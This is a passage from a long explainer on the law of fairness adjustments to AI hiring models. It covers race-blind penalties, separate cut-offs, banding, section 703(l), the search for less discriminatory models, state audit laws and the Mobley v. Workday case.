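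Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the majority should instead have compared each Asian American applicant's chances before and after the change, and those chances had fallen. He imagined a school where 15% of pupils are Black and a coach who, on the principal's orders, removes five of the team's ten Black players under a neutral rule that hides the reason. Black pupils would still be over-represented on the team, but Alito thought nobody would call the removals lawful.

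The two comparisons also give different answers for a hiring model. In the running example, the strong penalty reduces group A's share of the 248 places from 185 to 160 and raises B's from 63 to 88. A's pass rate falls from 31% to 27%, and B's rises from 16% to 22%. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, A has suffered no disparate impact because it still passes at a higher rate than B. Under Alito's approach, the change harmed A because it lost 25 places.

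The Fourth Circuit's approach is unlikely to protect an employer under Title VII, because Title VII gives rights to individuals. In *Teal*, a good overall result for Black employees did not defeat the claims of those the exam had excluded. A court could apply the same principle to a white applicant who lost out on an interview.

Alito's approach also has a gap, because it treats the old policy as the fair starting point. If the old model overrated group A, that group's members lost an advantage they should not have had. The blog post *Justice Alito's Hypocritical and Question-Begging Dissent in the Fairfax County Magnet School Case* (Dorf on Law, 2024) argues that the dissent assumed what it needed to prove.

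The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the Fourth Circuit case set no precedent. Only two justices dissented, though four votes are enough to take a case. In a similar case about Boston's selective schools, the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, had already cited the Fourth Circuit's reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling too, in December 2024. Lower courts therefore still mostly favour neutral policies with a racial aim, but *Callais* suggests the current Supreme Court may not.

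### Can a blind model reconstruct race or sex?

Some computer scientists doubt that "race-blind" is an accurate description of these models. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine methods that use group data in training and hide it at scoring. Suppose the other predictors identify a person's group exactly, so that group = g(predictors). Any rule that uses the group openly then has a blind equivalent:

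score(predictors, group) = score(predictors, g(predictors))

The rule on the right never receives the applicant's race or sex, but it gives each applicant the same score as the rule on the left. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect.

Predictors usually reveal group membership only in part, and a model trained to equalise hiring rates may then reward irrelevant traits associated with a group. The paper illustrates this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men averaged 11 years to women's five. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring. The trained model nearly equalised hiring rates, but it did so by rewarding long hair. Several women with at least 12 years' experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with less experience gained places.

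A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained model raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.71 to 0.78. In doing so, it turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women whose other characteristics were typical of male applicants.

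The paper proves that separate cut-offs for each group give the best accuracy for any required ratio and preserve the ranking within each group. Separate cut-offs brought the admissions ratio to about 1 with less than a 1% drop in accuracy. Employment law nevertheless prefers the less accurate method, because separate cut-offs openly treat applicants differently by group.

The hair example is artificial, and Lipton and colleagues say they would not expect an employer to use hair length knowingly. Their result still matters because a rejected short-haired woman could argue that the model penalised her for being unlike other women, and the employer could not defend hair length as job-related. The result also weakens the fallback defence under *Brennan*, because a model that harms some women is not a plan that benefits all of them.

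The objection is much weaker against a model that only gives less weight to job-related predictors. With the light penalty, the earlier résumé model doesn't reward anything irrelevant and still favours applicants with better records, but the extreme penalty reorders applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. A developer can guard against this by leaving out predictors with no plausible link to the work and rejecting any model that lowers an applicant's score for having a useful qualification.

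### Correcting an error or pursuing a balance

A developer might use group data to check the model for mistakes or to reach a chosen pass rate. The law probably treats these two purposes differently, even if the resulting models look alike.

In the running example, the score gap is 0.5 and scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance, so they predict a performance difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If the real difference is 0.1, the scores underrate group B by 0.1. Removing that error requires narrowing the score gap to 0.25, which raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.51 to 0.73. Reaching 0.8 requires a gap of 0.18, at which point the model slightly overrates group B. The employer can say that it was improving its predictions up to a ratio of 0.73, but its only remaining reason to narrow the gap further is to raise the ratio.

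Even the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion condemns only actions whose purpose is to alter racial balance, which leaves room for correcting a model's errors. In *Ricci*, the Court likewise asked whether New Haven had strong evidence that its test was deficient. The employer's case is even stronger if it checks for errors in both directions and would also have corrected a model that underrated white applicants. If it looks only for errors that hurt one group, a court may decide that race was a motivating factor.

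The evidence must come from a trustworthy measure of performance. HireVue's ordinary model already slightly overrated Black instructors compared with their recorded ratings, so an employer could not call a penalty on that model a correction without showing that the ratings themselves were unfair. A general wish for diversity will not replace that evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel says racial diversity cannot be a business necessity, and quotes a 2026 appeals court ruling, *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

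Many employers will have no clear proof of error and will want a smaller gap with little loss of validity. The safest precedent for them to follow is *Hayden*, where the experts put validity ahead of the smallest gap. A developer can do the same by setting a minimum validity in writing beforehand, then choosing the model with the smallest gap among those that meet it. This is weaker than a claim to have corrected an error, because the developer still makes the final choice based on the gap, but it leaves no record of a racial quota.

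### Public and private employers

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, so a city or state agency can face both constitutional and Title VII claims over its model. If a court finds a racial purpose, the agency must satisfy strict scrutiny, which normally means showing that it was remedying specific past discrimination. Nassau County could point to a long record of litigation, but a city that has just bought a résumé screener usually cannot.

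*Callais* and *Coalition for TJ* are constitutional cases about government decisions, so neither directly governs a private company. The Office of Legal Counsel tries to connect them to private hiring by arguing that the government may not pressure companies into race-based decisions. That argument, if correct, is a reason to narrow disparate impact law, but it doesn't show that a company breaks Title VII when it trains a model to narrow a racial gap.

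A rejected applicant would have to show that from Title VII's own wording, which bars an employer from acting "because of such individual's race". A private employer can answer that no individual's race affected any score. This is a good answer, but it might not succeed, because *Ricci* was itself a Title VII ruling.

The EEOC can sue private employers, but only the Justice Department can bring the federal government's Title VII suits against state and local employers. A public employer that uses a fairness penalty therefore risks a lawsuit from the Justice Department, whose lawyers have called the purpose of such a penalty discriminatory.

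## May scores or cut-offs be adjusted by group?

Most post-processing methods need the applicant's race or sex, even if the model never receives it, because they leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its scores or decisions by group. This is the most direct way to close a gap between groups, and it can do so with very little loss of accuracy. US law bans it for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, although one appeals court has allowed different fitness standards for men and women. European law also forbids most of it, but leaves more room to consider group membership when choosing between nearly equal candidates.

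### Separate cut-offs

Suppose the employer in the running example wants equal pass rates and still has 248 places. It must pass 24.8% of each group, so the cut-off rises to 0.68 above A's mean for group A and falls to 0.18 above A's mean for group B. The employer then selects about 149 people from A and 99 from B, instead of 185 and 63. About 36 people from A, who scored between 0.50 and 0.68, lose their places to 36 from B, who scored between 0.18 and 0.50.

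If the scores are unbiased and correlate at 0.4 with performance, the loss in quality is tiny. The table compares this loss with that from the earlier race-blind model, whose extreme penalty also equalises pass rates. Performance is in standard deviations above A's average.

| Method | From A | From B | Average expected performance of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 185 | 63 | 0.44 |
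| Separate cut-offs | 149 | 99 | 0.43 |
| Race-blind model, extreme penalty | 149 | 99 | 0.28 |

Hickman and colleagues cite reviews suggesting that post-processing harms validity more than the other two families of methods. Post-processing looks better in the table because the example assumes scores that work equally well in both groups. Some post-processing methods also change more than the cut-off.

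In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro objected that equal pass rates ignore who is qualified. They proposed "equal opportunity", under which people who would succeed pass at the same rate in every group. Suppose success means performing better than A's average. About 300 people in A and 168 in B would succeed, but the single cut-off passes 42% of the 300 and 25% of the 168. The rates differ even though the scores are unbiased, because an applicant from B scores 0.42 lower on average than an equally good performer from A. Equalising the rates requires cut-offs of about 0.66 for A and 0.21 for B, which select 153 people from A and 95 from B.

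Equalised odds also requires people who would not succeed to pass at the same rate in each group. A single cut-off per group usually cannot meet both requirements, so the method may give a group two cut-offs and choose between them at random for each applicant. An employer would find that hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

### Group-wise calibration and reject option classification

Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match actual outcomes, so that about 60% of the applicants given a 60% chance of success should succeed. If 70% of the group B applicants with that score succeed, the developer raises their score to 70%. Calibration can also widen a gap between groups, because it lowers a group's scores if the model overrated that group, as HireVue's model did with Black instructors.

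Reject option classification, which Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed in 2012, changes only decisions near the cut-off, where they reasoned that prejudice matters most. The developer chooses a zone around the cut-off, accepts everyone in it from the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone in it from the advantaged group. If the zone in the running example runs from 0.18 to 0.68, the method picks the same 248 people as the two separate cut-offs, so a court would have little reason to treat the two methods differently.

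### From within-group scoring to the 1991 ban

The US government used a similar method decades before computer scientists did. In 1981 the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, gave state job centres a new way to report each applicant's score on its General Aptitude Test Battery, as a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic or everyone else. The National Academies report that, for one family of jobs, a raw score of 283 from a Black applicant and 327 from a white applicant both became a percentile score of 70. Job centres referred people in order of percentile, and employers did not see which group an applicant belonged to.

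Applicants could easily misunderstand their results. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article in *Reason* magazine, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of test takers nationwide. The handout did not mention race.

In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the practice as discriminatory, and the Labor Department asked the National Research Council for advice. The council's committee reported in 1989 that within-group scoring was race-conscious but scientifically justified. The test predicted performance only modestly, so it rejected good workers more often in the lower-scoring groups, as the 42% and 25% pass rates above illustrate.

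Opponents could reply that two people with the same unbiased score have the same expected performance, whatever their group, so choosing a lower scorer means choosing someone expected to perform worse. This is as correct as the committee's comparison, which was between people who would perform equally well. When groups differ in average score and the test is imperfect, one cut-off cannot satisfy both sides.

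After "race-norming" (adjusting test scores by race) became a public controversy, Congress banned it with support from both parties and almost no resistance. The ban became section 703(l) of Title VII as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The same act wrote disparate impact into the statute, so it made employers explicitly liable for unjustified gaps in test results while banning the simplest way to remove them.

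### Section 703(l), clause by clause

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) prints the ban as a single sentence. It names three forbidden acts and several conditions:

- **"Adjust the scores of".** This covers bonus points, within-group percentiles and group-wise calibration. The section makes no exception for an adjustment that makes the scores more accurate.
- **"Use different cutoff scores for".** This covers separate cut-offs, whether the employer wants equal pass rates or equal opportunity.
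- **"Otherwise alter the results of".** This covers reject option classification, which leaves the score alone but turns a rejection into an acceptance.
- **"Employment related tests".** An automatically scored interview or questionnaire is a test in the ordinary sense. A résumé screener is less clearly one, because the applicant answers no questions.
- **"In connection with the selection or referral of applicants".** This covers employment agencies as well as employers, and the section also extends to promotion. A researcher who calculates group-adjusted scores that decide nobody's application is outside it.
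- **"On the basis of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".** A change that applies equally to everyone is not on the basis of race merely because it affects groups differently. An adjustment based on a race that software guessed from a surname probably is.

Even if a résumé screener does not count as a test, a lower cut-off for one race would still be disparate treatment under section 703(a)(1), and race would be a motivating factor under section 703(m).

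Section 703(l), which bans adjusting scores by group, has no business necessity defence. An employer's best remaining argument relies on section 116 of the 1991 act, which preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law". The employer could claim that this covers score adjustments made under a plan of the kind the Supreme Court upheld in *Weber* and *Johnson*. That reading would leave little of the ban, and the majority in *Ricci* did not support it. The majority reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the test to get a better racial distribution. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and concludes that Title VII does not authorise any racial preferences.

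### Age and disability

Section 703(l) does not cover age or disability. Federal age law allows preferences for older workers, so an employer may set a lower cut-off for applicants aged 40 and over than for younger ones, unless state law forbids it, but may not set a higher one.

The Americans with Disabilities Act sometimes requires employers to adjust a test, for example by giving extra time as a reasonable accommodation. Employers must also choose tests that measure the relevant skill and not the impairment. Since 2008, the act has not allowed claims of discrimination for not being disabled. A lower cut-off for disabled applicants is therefore lawful under the act, but it is hard to automate because employers generally may not ask about disability before making an offer. In practice, employers adjust the test for applicants who request it.

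### Sex-normed fitness tests

The main litigation over group-specific cut-offs since 1991 has concerned push-up tests. Many employers set different minimums for men and women, and *Columbia Law Review*'s *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII* reports that at least four Justice Department law enforcement agencies do so.

The FBI built its test by trying four events on 322 trainees in 2003. It set the minimum for each event one standard deviation below each sex's average, which came to 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women. About 84% of each sex met the minimum. This is the same procedure as choosing a separate cut-off for each group to equalise pass rates.

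Jay Bauer, a trainee agent, passed everything at the FBI Academy in 2009 except the fitness test. On his fifth and last attempt he did 29 push-ups, enough for a woman to pass but not a man. He sued under both the general ban on sex discrimination and section 703(l), and in 2014 a trial judge ruled for him on both. The judge applied the test from *Manhart*, which is whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for their sex.

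The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Bauer v. Lynch* (King, 2016), reasoning that equally fit men and women show their fitness differently. An employer may therefore set different fitness standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and "impose an equal burden of compliance on both men and women". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Bauer v. Sessions* (2017), the trial court, the Eastern District of Virginia, ruled for the FBI because about 99% of both sexes had passed between 2004 and 2012.

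Bauer had pointed out that from 2005 to 2012 the FBI dismissed 22 men and no women for failing only the push-ups. The judge answered that Bauer had not tested whether chance explained this. If men made up four-fifths of trainees, as in the 2003 study, all 22 would be men by chance less than 1% of the time. But Bauer's figures left out 2004, when five women failed the push-ups, and the 22 men were a tiny share of more than 6,000 trainees.

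The appeals court never explained why requiring 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women does not count as using "different cutoff scores" on the basis of sex. Section 703(l) contains no exception for equal burdens. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court later returned to *Manhart*'s focus on the individual, so another court might side with Bauer.

An employer could try to extend the Fourth Circuit's ruling to interviews by claiming that equally qualified men and women show their ability differently in them. The argument would probably fail, because the court limited its rule to physical fitness and relied on differences between male and female bodies, which usually don't explain a gap in an interview model's scores. The ruling does not support adjusting scores or cut-offs by race.

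An employer that uses one cut-off for everyone may also be sued. In *Candemeres v. Mullin*, filed in May 2026, three women challenge the push-up requirements for US customs officers. Every applicant must do 12 push-ups in a minute, and every trainee must do 24 by the end of the academy. Between 2009 and 2017, 19% of the women who took the first test (2,047 of 10,996) failed its push-up component. The plaintiffs argue that the test cannot measure what the job requires, because serving officers never have to repeat it. These are allegations, and an EEOC judge rejected the claim in 2020.

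The safest response to such a gap is to test what the job requires. In 1999 the Third Circuit held that a cut-off with disparate impact must measure the minimum qualification for the job, and told the lower court to review the Philadelphia transit police's 12-minute limit for a 1.5-mile run under that standard. It also suggested, in a footnote, separate cut-offs that would exclude 80% of men and 80% of women. The Fourth Circuit relied on that footnote, but an employer doesn't need separate cut-offs if it can show that its single cut-off is the minimum the job requires.

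### Score banding

Banding is the one post-processing method that psychologists designed for hiring. It starts from measurement error. Someone who takes a test twice rarely gets the same score, so small differences between people may mean nothing. The usual formula has two steps:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

band width = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

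Reliability measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the test ranks people. The factor √2 appears because both scores being compared contain error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a test with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.32 and the band is 0.88 wide. The employer treats everyone within a band as equal and chooses among them using other criteria. A fixed band stays in place until the employer has hired everyone in it. A sliding band moves down each time the employer hires the top scorer.

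Suppose the employer in the running example centres such a band on its cut-off, so that it runs from 0.06 to 0.94. Above it are 104 people from A and 30 from B, who all get places. The other 114 places go to people in the band, which holds 182 from A and 85 from B. The outcome depends on the tie-break:

| Tie-break | From A | From B | B's pass rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one cut-off) | 185 | 63 | 0.51 |
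| Lottery | 182 | 66 | 0.55 |
| Everyone from B first | 133 | 115 | 1.30 |

A lottery within the band barely changes the ratio, because most people in the band belong to A and everyone above it already has a place. A second assessment on which the groups do equally well would produce the same numbers as the lottery but select better candidates. Preferring B within the band lowers A's pass rate to 0.77 of B's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Hickman and colleagues also conclude that banding may not reduce adverse impact unless the employer uses group membership to choose within bands.

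Courts have mostly accepted the bands. In 1991 the Second Circuit upheld an order that Bridgeport, Connecticut, use them when promoting police officers. A year later the Ninth Circuit let San Francisco's police department count race as one factor within a band, under a settlement of an earlier discrimination suit. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), white firefighters argued that banding was race-norming. Judge Richard Posner disagreed, comparing banding to a school's switch from number grades to letter grades. He added that banding would be race-norming if an employer adopted it to make lower Black scores look higher.

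Using the same bands for everyone, for measurement reasons, is therefore legally secure in the US, but breaking ties by race or sex is not. The San Francisco ruling relied on *Johnson* and on a court-supervised settlement, and it predates *Ricci*. Choosing one of two tied applicants because of race is disparate treatment under section 703(a)(1), even if nobody's score changed and section 703(l) therefore does not apply. Posner's remark also creates a risk for an employer that widens its bands after looking at the racial results.

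Banding also has scientific weaknesses. The psychologist Frank Schmidt objected in 1991 that the higher scorer of two people in a band is still likely to perform better, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The person just below the band also does not differ significantly from most people in it, so the method gives no consistent basis for where the band should end. And less reliable tests get wider bands. Lowering reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 widens the band from 0.88 to 1.52 standard deviations.

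### Score changes that ignore group membership

A developer can also adjust scores by a rule that applies to everyone. To narrow the gap, the rule must either pass more people or change their ranking. Lowering the single cut-off raises the ratio, but in the running example the employer must pass about 750 of the 1,000 applicants to get it above 0.8. That can work for a cheap first screen if the employer can afford to assess those 750 people by a better method afterwards.

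Regressor distribution control, proposed in 2021, changes the ranking. The developer finds the predictors that contribute most to the gap and compresses their values before they enter the trained model. For example, a three-year career break might enter the model as one year. An algorithm searches for the amount of compression that best balances accuracy against reducing the gap. Scoring does not require knowing any applicant's group.

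The effect resembles giving a predictor less weight, which narrowed the gap with little loss in the earlier résumé model. But that model was invented, and Hickman and colleagues found little empirical research on whether group-agnostic post-processing works. Employers that can retrain their models have better-tested options, so the method mainly suits those that bought a closed product and control only its inputs and outputs.

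Section 703(l) should not apply, since the rule adjusts nobody's score by race. The question of motive is the same as for a fairness penalty. The employer should settle the rule before scoring real applicants.

### Where the European answer may differ

Europe has no equivalent of section 703(l). A court there would ask whether the adjustment is direct discrimination and, if so, whether it qualifies as positive action. That requires that the candidates be nearly equal in merit, that the preference not be automatic, and that an individual assessment be able to override it.

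| Method | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, within-group percentiles | Unlawful | Very likely unlawful |
| Group-wise calibration | Unlawful | Doubtful |
| Reject option classification, automatic | Unlawful | Very likely unlawful |
| Preference close to the cut-off, after individual review | Very likely unlawful | Possibly lawful; in the UK only if it is not a policy |
| Bands with a neutral tie-break | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
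| Group-agnostic score changes | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Sex-specific fitness minimums | Lawful in the Fourth Circuit, unsettled elsewhere | Unsettled |

Separate cut-offs fail on merit because they pass people from group B who scored up to half a standard deviation lower than rejected people from group A. The equal-opportunity version still prefers lower scorers as a group, because the employer cannot know which individuals would succeed. Automatic reject option classification fails on all three conditions unless the zone is very narrow, and even then it lacks an override.

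Calibration is the hardest case. It is meant to correct an error, so Weerts and colleagues' argument that correcting a biased model is not a preference fits it well. That argument fails in the US because section 703(l) forbids adjusting scores by group even when the adjustment is accurate. It might succeed in Europe if the employer can prove the error, but the obstacle is *Test-Achats*, in which the court rejected accurate group averages as a defence.

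Bands could help a European employer show that two candidates are of "substantially equivalent" merit, but the standard formula produces wide bands. At a validity of 0.4, candidates at the top and bottom of a band 0.88 standard deviations wide differ by 0.35 standard deviations in expected performance. A court might accept that the test cannot reliably distinguish two candidates and still refuse to treat their merit as equivalent. The much narrower band that Weerts and colleagues suggest is easier to defend if a recruiter reviews each case. In the US, the recruiter's review would not make a group preference lawful.

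A single fitness standard for both sexes can also be hard to justify under European law. In *Kalliri* (2017), a woman challenged the Greek police academy's minimum height of 1.70 metres for men and women. The European Court of Justice held that the rule disadvantaged far more women than men, and doubted that Greece could justify it, since many police tasks require no particular strength. It noted that the Greek armed forces and coastguard accepted women at 1.60 metres. That remark suggests the Court might accept separate minimums, but it did not have to rule on them. An employer defending separate minimums would argue that a man and a woman who do the same number of push-ups are not in comparable situations, which restates the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in terms of European law.

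## Must an employer look for a fairer model, and may it switch during hiring?

A developer with several finished models can narrow a gap between groups by comparing the models' results by group at the testing stage and choosing among them. The comparison requires group data, but the chosen model scores every applicant by the same rule. US federal law does not require employers to make this comparison. New York City requires an audit, testing is useful as evidence in several states, and from December 2027 the EU will require developers to look for bias in their data. In the US, whether an employer may replace a model later depends mostly on whether it has already scored the applicants.

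### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 past employees, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Half of each group were good at the job.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good people rejected, A / B | 4 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| Weak people accepted, A / B | 8 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| Selected from A | 34 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Selected from B | 14 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
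| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Each model selects 48 people and misjudges 20. Model 1's mistakes mostly favour A, while Model 2's are spread more evenly. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues, whenever a model is less accurate than the best possible one, another model exists that is about as accurate but makes different predictions. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes these differences in predictions from procedural multiplicity, in which models reach the same accuracy through different calculations. For example, a linear formula and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, may be equally accurate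 and even pick the same people. The adverse impact ratio changes only if the models pick different people.

A search for a fairer model has five steps:

1. Train many versions, varying the algorithm, the predictors, the settings and the random starting point.
2. Score the same test sample with each version, and record its validity and group gap.
3. Discard every version whose validity falls below a minimum set in advance.
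4. Choose the version with the smallest gap among those that remain.
5. Test that version once on people who played no part in the earlier steps.

Random variation alone may not give an employer much choice, since HireVue's ordinary models all had similar gaps. An employer has more to choose from if the search includes models trained with a fairness penalty.

### What a search cannot establish

A model that looks fairer in testing may not be fairer to new applicants. Suppose 20 versions of the résumé model all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.51, and the developer tests each on a different sample of 1,000 applicants. The version that looks fairest will typically show a ratio of about 0.65 by chance. Developers usually test every version on the same people, which reduces this error but does not remove it. The fifth step guards against it by using a final sample that did not influence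 the choice.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, draws the same distinction between hindsight and prediction. Once the outcomes for a fixed set of people are known, someone can almost always construct a less discriminatory model for them. It is harder to know which model will do better on people nobody has scored yet. So if a rejected applicant's expert produces a fairer model after the fact, that does not show the employer could have identified it beforehand.

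The paper also proves that finding the fairest model at a given level of accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem in a practical amount of time. If applicants fall into 30 types and a model accepts or rejects each type, there are more than a billion possible models. A developer can check a few hundred and report the best, but cannot prove that nothing better exists. Black, Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the least discriminatory model is difficult to find, but that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly improve on the first one. Laufer and colleagues also found that search methods needing little computation work well in practice.

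If the groups' recorded outcomes differ, a model cannot be perfectly accurate and also select both groups at the same rate. In the earlier 100 records, 30 of 60 people from A and 10 of 40 from B passed the interview. A perfect model would select those 40 people, for a ratio of 0.5. To reach 0.8 while selecting all 30 from A, it would have to accept six people from B who failed, so its accuracy could not exceed 94%. Real hiring models are far less accurate than that, which leaves room for improvement, so an employer is usually wrong to blame its model's low ratio entirely on the groups' different pass rates.

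*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) is more sceptical about how much choice equally good models offer. When an employer has more qualified applicants than places, many shortlists would serve it equally well, but the models a developer finds may produce only a few of them. If these models all learned from ratings that undervalue the same people, they will all reject those people. The paper's case study concerned healthcare, but the problem applies equally to hiring. Changing the ground truth the models learn from addresses it better than searching longer for another model.

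### Federal law: a penalty for refusing, but no duty to search

Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact, but it does not explicitly require the employer to look for one. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), a case about police promotions, the Seventh Circuit held that plaintiffs must present a viable alternative and give the employer a chance to adopt it. An employer that never searches may therefore not have refused any alternative before it is sued.

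Black, Kim and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for a fairer model. Their main reason is that multiplicity weakens the usual defence of a model, because an employer may need an accurate model but rarely needs a particular one when others are as accurate. The employer or its vendor also has the training data and can retrain the model cheaply, which a rejected applicant cannot do. The main practical objection is that a search has no natural end. A court could handle that by asking how many versions the developer tried and why it stopped, much as courts already ask whether a validation study was adequate.

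Regulators were moving towards a duty to search for fairer models in 2024. Laufer and colleagues found that a range of federal and state agencies had told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The federal government has since reversed course. The EEOC removed its 2023 advice, and the Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026. Employers that search now do so to prepare for private lawsuits and state law.

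### What states and cities require

| Law | Date | Testing | Duty to narrow a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Independent audit every year | None |
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Optional, but counts as evidence | Only through liability for discrimination |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | None | Only through liability for discrimination |
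| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | None | Only through existing discrimination law |

In New York City, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer need not change a tool with a ratio of 0.4.

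For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the running example, 57.9% of A and 38.2% of B do, so the published ratio would be 0.66. The employer's real cut-off is higher and gives a ratio of 0.51, so the audit makes a selective employer look fairer than it is.

The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers that think the law does not cover their tool need not post anything, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 373 broke it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation and a December 2025 state audit that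 criticised the city's enforcement. The auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies that the city had reviewed, whereas the city had found one.

**California.** The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. In a lawsuit, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. This is the strongest incentive in current US law to look for a fairer model, because failing to test or ignoring a bad result can count against the employer.

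California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover larger businesses whose systems make significant decisions without real human involvement. These businesses must give notice and normally let people opt out or appeal to a person. They need not do so for a system they use only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception will want test results to support it.

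AI Law Tracker lists Illinois's HB 3773 as in effect since 1 January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to forbid using AI that has the "effect" of discriminating in hiring, so an applicant need not prove intent. Employers must also give notice that they use AI, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. A developer who infers race from surnames and addresses to test a model would be wise to get legal advice, since the zip code ban has no clear exception for testing.

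Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to assess their systems every year, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies on disclosure. From 1 January 2027, an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated system. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the system's role and explain how to ask for more information, including the system's version number. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision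 and may not simply default to the system's output.

Employers and vendors must keep compliance records for three years. These can include version numbers, change logs and notes on significant mitigation changes. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court then divides fault between employer and vendor, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. In such a case, the version records could help an employer show when and why it retrained a model, or help an applicant ask whether an earlier version would have selected them.

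Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on egregious and intentional violations.

### The federal effort against state AI laws

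A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a further proposal in July that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact also asked the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability.

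An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Employers should therefore expect the California and Colorado rules to apply from January.

Title VII itself may be the more serious threat to state bias rules. Section 708 preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A state could not, for example, order employers to use separate cut-offs by race. If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that even a neutral change is discrimination when its purpose is racial balance, employers could use section 708 to challenge a state duty to reduce racial gaps. New York City's audit rule would be safer, since it only requires employers to measure the gaps and publish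 the results.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important US case on hiring software concerns a vendor, not an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and never succeeded, and that some rejections came within hours. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, but the judge, Rita Lin in San Francisco, has settled several preliminary questions:

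- **July 2024.** Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers that used its software, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. She kept the disparate impact claims and dismissed those of intentional discrimination.
- **May 2025.** She provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, quotes her view that their claims "rise and fall together", despite their different qualifications.
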